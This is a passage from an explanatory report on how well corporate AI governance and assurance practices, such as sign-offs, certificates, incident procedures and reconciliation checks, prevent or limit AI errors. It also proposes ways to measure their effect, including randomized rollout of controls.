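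Survey respondents may not hear about failures their colleagues have noticed. In a British survey of transformation and AI projects, reported by IT Brief UK, 24% of leaders said bad news is softened on its way up, and 23% said staff stay quiet about programmes they think are failing.

Public databases of incidents can't show how often AI fails, because nobody knows how many uses of AI produced the incidents. The AI Incident Database added 179 incidents between August and October 2026, according to Mills. Oxford Economics says such databases also rely on volunteers' submissions and don't record incidents consistently. A rising count could therefore mean worse systems, more use or more diligent volunteers.

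Even establishing which companies have a control is hard. In EY (2025), 80% of the British companies interviewed said they had escalation procedures in case an AI agent behaved unexpectedly. In BSI's poll from the same year, 29% of organisations in eight countries had an incident process. The wording and samples differ, but a gap this large suggests that some companies count a paragraph in a general security policy as a procedure and others don't.

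### Comparisons between companies

Kroll comes closest to comparing companies with and without good controls. It found that 89% of companies with very low security maturity had suffered a security incident involving AI in two years, compared with 54% of those with very high maturity. Kroll concludes that strong foundations "directly translate to AI security resilience".

Mature companies should notice more incidents, so better detection doesn't explain this result, and the true gap may be wider than the reported one. Reverse causation is a more serious possibility. Both the ratings and the incidents are self-reported, and a manager who has just dealt with a breach may rate the company's security lower because of it. The comparison also covers a company's security as a whole, so it can't show the effect of any one practice, and it provides no evidence about wrong revenue figures because it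 includes only security incidents.

Better-governed companies differ in many ways besides governance. BSI reports that 34% of large enterprises have an AI governance programme, compared with 16% of small and medium-sized ones. The share is 28% among organisations over ten years old and 11% among those under five. A large, old company has more money for engineers and more experience with audits, both of which could reduce errors without an AI governance programme. It probably also uses AI for more tasks, which creates more opportunities for error. A fair comparison would need to match companies on size, age, spending and AI use, and Kroll's published figures don't do this.

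BSI, which sells help with assigning responsibility for AI, found little evidence that any particular arrangement, such as a chief AI officer or a governance council, has proved best at preventing failures.

The evidence is better for checks on individual answers, because researchers can assign these checks at random or test them on the same questions. For instance, readers who saw source passages caught about twice as many wrong answers as readers who saw the model's own justification. But no study of this kind has compared companies that keep an inventory, require a sign-off or hold a certificate with similar companies that don't.

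### Repair instead of prevention

The best argument for assurance is that it can limit the damage from an error even when it doesn't prevent the first one. Suppose the garage chain's outdated definition spoils ten answers a week. If the monthly comparison with the accounts reveals the problem after four weeks, 40 wrong answers will have gone out, compared with 520 if nobody notices for a year. The comparison would therefore prevent 92% of that year's wrong answers.

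The Deloitte case supports this argument. The report's references did not prevent its errors, but they helped outsiders discover them. Rudge could show that the papers didn't exist because the report named them. Without references, the same claims would have been much harder to challenge.

Assurance also settles in advance who has to act when something goes wrong. After the Air Canada ruling, a company can hardly expect to blame its chatbot for what it tells customers, but responsibility inside the company is often vague. If the finance director has signed off on the definition of revenue, a manager who doubts a revenue figure knows whom to call, and the director has a personal reason to get it fixed.

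This defence depends on companies learning from what they find. In IBM's executive poll, only 40% of organisations whose board or senior leaders had dealt with an AI incident changed their governance policy or framework in response. The other 60% weren't necessarily negligent, since correcting one faulty definition may not require a new policy. But recording incidents doesn't prevent further failures if the company changes neither the system nor the policy.

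### Certificates and routine approvals

Critics of assurance argue that companies end up optimising for the paperwork. An ISO/IEC 42001 certificate doesn't cover the accuracy of an assistant's answers, so it may even do harm if a customer sees it and stops asking for test results.

Human review can have the same problem. A reviewer who approves ten revenue figures a week and almost never finds a fault has less and less reason to read the SQL. The log looks the same whether the reviewer spent fifteen minutes on each figure or clicked "approve" ten times in a row, so an auditor who checks only that every figure has an approval will pass both. Recording the time spent would expose the fastest clicking, but a reviewer could leave the window open. Planting known errors is a better test because the reviewer has to find them to pass.

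Procedures that nobody has tested may fail in an emergency. In a 2026 poll of European security, audit and risk specialists by ISACA, their professional association, 59% did not know how quickly their organisation could halt an AI system after a security incident, and 21% said it could do so within half an hour. Many of these organisations may well have a written procedure for this. The garage chain could test its own procedure in an afternoon by switching off its assistant without warning and timing how long it takes for every manager to lose access.

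This criticism is strongest against practices that produce only a document, such as a policy or a signature. It applies much less to the monthly comparison with the accounts, which can show that the two totals disagree. A company with limited time for assurance should therefore start with practices that can reveal a problem.

### Measuring the effect of a control

The evidence would be far more useful if companies published the number of uses alongside the number of failures, such as 14 wrong figures among 2,600 that reached payroll. They would also need to re-check a random sample of answers, including those nobody had questioned, to estimate how many errors they missed. Without both numbers, a company that checks carefully can appear worse than others because it finds more of its errors.

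The other change is to introduce controls in random order. The garage chain could require finance to approve bonus figures at ten workshops in January, chosen by lot, and at ten more in each of the next three quarters, until all 40 have the control. Because the workshops share one assistant, a new model or definition affects all of them at once, so comparing workshops within the same quarter removes its influence. Someone who doesn't know which workshops have the control would re-check a random sample of the figures actually used for bonuses.

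If approval halved the share of wrong figures from 5% to 2.5%, the chain would need to re-check about 900 figures in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. At 20 minutes each, re-checking all 1,800 would take 600 hours. The chain's managers ask only about 200 questions a week, and few of those concern bonuses, so it would probably have too few figures for the trial. A software supplier could run the same trial across hundreds of customers that agreed to take part.

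A trial within one company would also miss part of the benefit. When finance finds a faulty definition in a figure from the Leeds workshop and corrects it, the other 39 workshops get better answers too, including those without the control. Measuring that effect requires comparing whole companies. When more companies apply than certifying bodies have auditors for, the bodies could draw lots for who goes first, then check a sample of answers from the certified companies and from those still waiting. Both groups would have wanted the certificate, which removes one of the main differences between companies with and without one.
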